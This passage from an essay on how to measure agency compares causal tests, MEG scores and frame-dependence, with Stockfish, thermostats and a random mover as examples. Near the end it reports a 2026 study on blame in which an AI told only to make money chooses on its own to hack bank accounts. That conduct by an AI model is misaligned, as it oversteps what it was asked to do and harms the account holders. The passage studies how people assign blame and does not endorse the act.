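The comparison of agents and devices allows for agents that often miss the best action, but the observer still has to decide which actions are best. In chess, that depends on the opponent. When Leela starts without its queen, every move loses to a perfect opponent. An observer who assumes such an opponent will rate all its moves as equally good, so the goal of winning will predict its play no better than chance. If the observer instead assumes a human opponent, Leela's traps count as good moves, and the same games become evidence that it is an agent.

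Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure identifies all the agents in a system, and nothing else, if, among other conditions, every agent maximises expected utility however the experimenter changes the world. Stockfish's developers don't meet that standard, since they keep finding improvements they had missed. Under weaker conditions the procedure can still detect systems that adapt, but it may also report agents that aren't there. So whether Stockfish and its developers together count as an agent depends on whether an agent has to adapt perfectly or only purposefully.

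MEG also allows for any level of competence, but it assumes that worse moves are less likely. An engine that reliably misses one kind of checkmate therefore scores lower than its results deserve. The score also depends on whose valuation of the moves the observer uses. Suppose 10 of the 30 legal moves in a won position preserve the win. If the observer values moves by the true result, knowing the goal doesn't help predict which of the 10 the engine will play, and a move that preserves the win scores ln 3, or about 1.1. If the observer uses the engine's own evaluation, and the engine always plays its top-rated move, the score is ln 30, or about 3.4. The higher score is less impressive because it shows only that the engine plays the move it rates highest.

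*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) defines an agent relative to a specified standard of rationality and utility function, so whether something counts as an agent depends on which ones are chosen. The paper also shows that a group can count as a single agent under some standards of rationality but not under the usual one, in which an agent takes the best action given what everyone else is doing.

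### Four choices an observer makes

Abel and colleagues argue that *any* measurement of agency depends on a reference frame. They start from a widely used account of an agent as a system that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue it. They argue that an observer must make a separate choice for each condition before deciding whether a system meets it.

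An observer has to choose where to draw the boundary between an agent and its surroundings. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person with a stick, which we may treat as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. Similarly, we can draw the boundary around a whole neural network or only its last few layers, and that choice can change which policy is optimal.

The number of agents can also depend on how detailed the model is. Some learning programs have a *critic*, which tries to predict rewards accurately, and an *actor*, which chooses actions the critic rates highly. Kenton and colleagues find two agents in a detailed model of such a program and one in a coarser model. Together the two parts aim at the reward, although neither does so directly on its own. Jørgensen and colleagues explain this by showing that the coarser model is a faithful simplification of the detailed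 one.

**Source of action.** A bird is the source of its own flapping, but a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball isn't the source of its fall. To draw this distinction formally, Abel and colleagues use the causal test in *Discovering Agents*, whose results depend on which variables the observer includes. If the observer leaves out what a system really values, the test identifies the causes of that thing as the goal instead.

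We can ascribe the same goal to a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° and to a working one whose owner chose 20°, but most people would think only the working one's goal is meaningful. Abel and colleagues take from Dennett one principle that could justify this distinction, which is to ask whether the goal helps us understand the system.

The tests give different results for the broken thermostat. By the causal test it is not an agent, since it would do the same thing whatever effect that had. In the comparison of agents and devices, the rule "always output 20°" is already so simple that attributing a goal adds nothing to the explanation. But the thermostat gets the highest possible MEG if the observer treats the thermostat's output as the goal, as does any system that always responds the same way to the same input. MacDermott and colleagues warn that, for this reason, measuring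 how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would not be very informative.

Stockfish plays different moves in different positions but always follows the same program. Whether it adapts therefore depends on whether any change of output counts as adaptation or only a change in the program.

The table shows how these choices can pull the verdict on Stockfish either way.

| Choice | Favours calling Stockfish an agent | Counts against it |
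|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Include the interface that delivers its moves | Include only the search program |
| Source of action | Represent the engine's search in the causal model | Represent only the developers' decisions |
| Goal | Require the goal to predict chess moves | Require the goal to predict behaviour with new actions too |
| Adaptation | Count a new move in a new position | Count only a change in the program |

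Abel and colleagues call their case purely philosophical and leave a mathematical definition of a frame and a formal proof to later work. Their argument shows that an observer has to make these choices and that the choices can matter, but not that reasonable observers will usually disagree. Nearly everyone who studies a person looking for a train ticket would draw the boundary in roughly the same place and conclude that the person is an agent.

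### Looking inside the system

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* rejects frame-dependence in a footnote. Its objection is that agency would become "a property of perspective rather than of the system itself", and so could no longer be an objective feature of anything. Its alternative is to examine how a system processes information, and it distinguishes three classes:

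- **Class I** systems react to the current input and have no memory. An ordinary electrical resistor is an example.
- **Class II** systems have a memory but process information by a fixed rule. One example is a *memristor*, an electronic component whose resistance depends on the voltage or current it has received before.
- **Class III** systems change the rule itself in response to their own activity. In symbols, the system applies a transformation *T*<sub>t</sub> to its input *I*<sub>t</sub>, and its response *R*<sub>t</sub> helps determine the next transformation:

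$$R_t=T_t[I_t]+\varepsilon_t,\qquad T_{t+1}=G(T_t,R_t)$$

Here ε<sub>t</sub> is random noise and *G* is the rule for updating the transformation.

On this account, only Class III systems can be agents, though belonging to the class isn't enough. Kagan, Baccetti and their co-authors simulated one system of each class and plotted its output against a regularly varying input. The Class I switch jumped between two fixed responses. The memristor traced the same loop repeatedly, which is a sign of memory. A memristor with a mechanism that slowly adjusted its sensitivity traced a loop that drifted, which is a sign that its rule was changing.

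These measurements reflect real differences and don't depend on anyone's attitude to the system. But the classification depends on the observer more than it seems to. Thermostats are given as examples of both Class I and Class II, depending on the type. The simulated thermostat is even stranger, because its switch follows a timer and ignores the input.

A more basic problem is that we can treat the changing transformation in a Class III system as part of its memory. The update rule *G* stays the same, so the system then has a memory and a fixed rule, like a Class II system. Stockfish, for example, stores evaluations from earlier searches, and these can affect how it handles a later position. It belongs in Class II if we count the stored evaluations as memory, and in Class III if we count them as part of its rule for choosing moves. To separate the classes, we have to decide what counts as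 a change of rule, the choice Abel and colleagues describe under adaptation.

A slow mechanism that adjusts a fast one is often easy to recognise, so the distinction may still be useful in practice, even though it doesn't remove the observer's choice.

Some biologists and science writers also defend agency as a real property, at least of living things. *DiFrisco and Gawne response*, a reply to two critics of that idea, compares agency with phase transitions such as freezing, which are real even though they arise from interactions between molecules. The comparison is helpful, but it doesn't count against frames. A single water molecule is neither frozen nor liquid, so we have to consider many molecules before we can ask whether the water has frozen. The answer then doesn't depend on our preferences.

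### Does a frame make the answer arbitrary?

The result of a test for agency depends on the goal, the possible actions and the standard of rationality that the observer fixes, but observers who fix the same three get the same result. Similarly, a passenger sitting on a train is at rest relative to the train and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track, and anyone who uses the same frame gets the same speed.

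The comparison with speed is imperfect, though. Physicists can convert a speed measured from a train into one measured from the track, and they regard neither frame as mistaken. Abel and colleagues offer no way to convert between frames for agency, and some of those frames are worse than others.

We can see this with Shannon's random mover. Suppose a position has 30 legal moves, three of which are captures. If the observer records which of the 30 moves it plays, the random mover scores 0 on MEG for every possible goal. If the observer records only whether it captures a piece, it captures 10% of the time, and its score for keeping pieces on the board is

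$$0.1\ln 0.1+0.9\ln 0.9-\ln\tfrac12\approx 0.37.$$

That is almost twice the score of the mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time. The random mover appears to dislike captures only because the observer has treated 27 quiet moves as one option. Somebody who knew about all 30 moves would predict the same 10% without mentioning a goal. This is a good reason to reject the coarser frame, whether or not we want the random mover to be an agent.

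Abel and colleagues suggest that Dennett's appeal to usefulness could become a general principle for choosing frames by their power to predict or explain. This would rule out many silly frames but still leave more than one. A grandmaster preparing to play Stockfish predicts it best by treating it as an opponent that wants to win. A developer who can run a second copy with the same settings can predict its moves without assuming that goal. Both can be right, because they have different information and want to predict different things.

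Empty goals are an easier problem. Jørgensen and colleagues accept that anything counts as an agent if we assign it a utility function that gives every outcome the same value. This description makes no false predictions, but no useful ones either. They therefore call an agent *non-trivial* only if its behaviour would differ in at least two situations. This condition excludes the rock in the pipe but not much else, so it is a minimum requirement and doesn't measure how agentic a system is.

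Some social scientists object to measuring agency at all. In 2025 Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, argued that agency is something people attribute to one another and to machines, not a property that an individual has more or less of. They quote the anthropologist Laura Ahearn's view that "agency is not a quantity that can be measured". They also cite a study in which people who had talked to a chatbot differed on whether it seemed agent-like.

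The variation in people's attributions of agency is worth studying, but it doesn't make the measurements meaningless. A MEG score measures how well a goal predicts a system's behaviour, and it can be wrong whatever anyone thinks of the system. It would be clearer to say that this is what the tests measure, and to leave open whether it is all people mean by agency.

Frames become a problem when people can choose them after seeing which result each one gives. To advertise its software as autonomous, a company could draw the boundary around the software alone, then redraw it to include the user when something goes wrong. An observer can guard against this by stating the boundary, variables, goal and standard of rationality before running the test.

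### What a positive verdict allows

If a goal has predicted a system's behaviour well, an observer can reasonably use it to predict more behaviour *of the kind tested*. For example, someone who has measured Stockfish's play in thousands of tournament games can expect it to try to win the next one.

The measurement doesn't support predictions about very different situations. MacDermott and colleagues point out that two almost identical policies can have very different scores if one early choice takes them to different places. Suppose that two chess engines play brilliantly in one family of openings and at random in another, and differ only in their first move. The engine whose first move always leads to the first family looks strongly goal-directed, while the other always ends up in the second family, where its moves look aimless. We couldn't use either engine's score to predict how it would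 play if an opponent forced it into the other family.

MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the environment, as in the causal test, could help separate a system's true goals from those that merely fit its behaviour so far. They also think that looking inside a neural network might eventually reveal its goals more reliably than watching its behaviour. But testing how Stockfish responds to a new stalemate rule would reveal little about what it would do with a command line, because the two changes have hardly anything in common.

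A low score doesn't prove that a system lacks a goal, since the observer may have measured the wrong thing. If a program played chess only to keep its opponent online, its moves might look weak and erratic to someone who measured wins, but purposeful to someone who measured the length of each game.

Finding that a system is an agent also does not establish that it is responsible for what it does. If a player secretly copies moves from Stockfish in a tournament, the engine has chosen every move and would score well on a test of goal-directedness, but the arbiter still punishes the player. Timaite and Castelle worry that calling AI models agents could shift blame away from the companies that make them, though the label alone is no reason to do so.

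People don't assign blame based on goal-directedness alone. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) asked participants about cases in which a person and an AI made money by hacking bank accounts. When one told the other to hack the accounts and the other did it, participants blamed the human more, whether the human gave the order or carried it out. When one told the other only to make money and the other decided to hack the accounts, participants put more blame on the hacker, whether human or AI.

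This shows how people judge such cases, which may differ from how they should judge them. But the participants were responding to who gave the instruction and who chose the crime, and a measure of how well a goal predicts the AI's behaviour doesn't include either fact.
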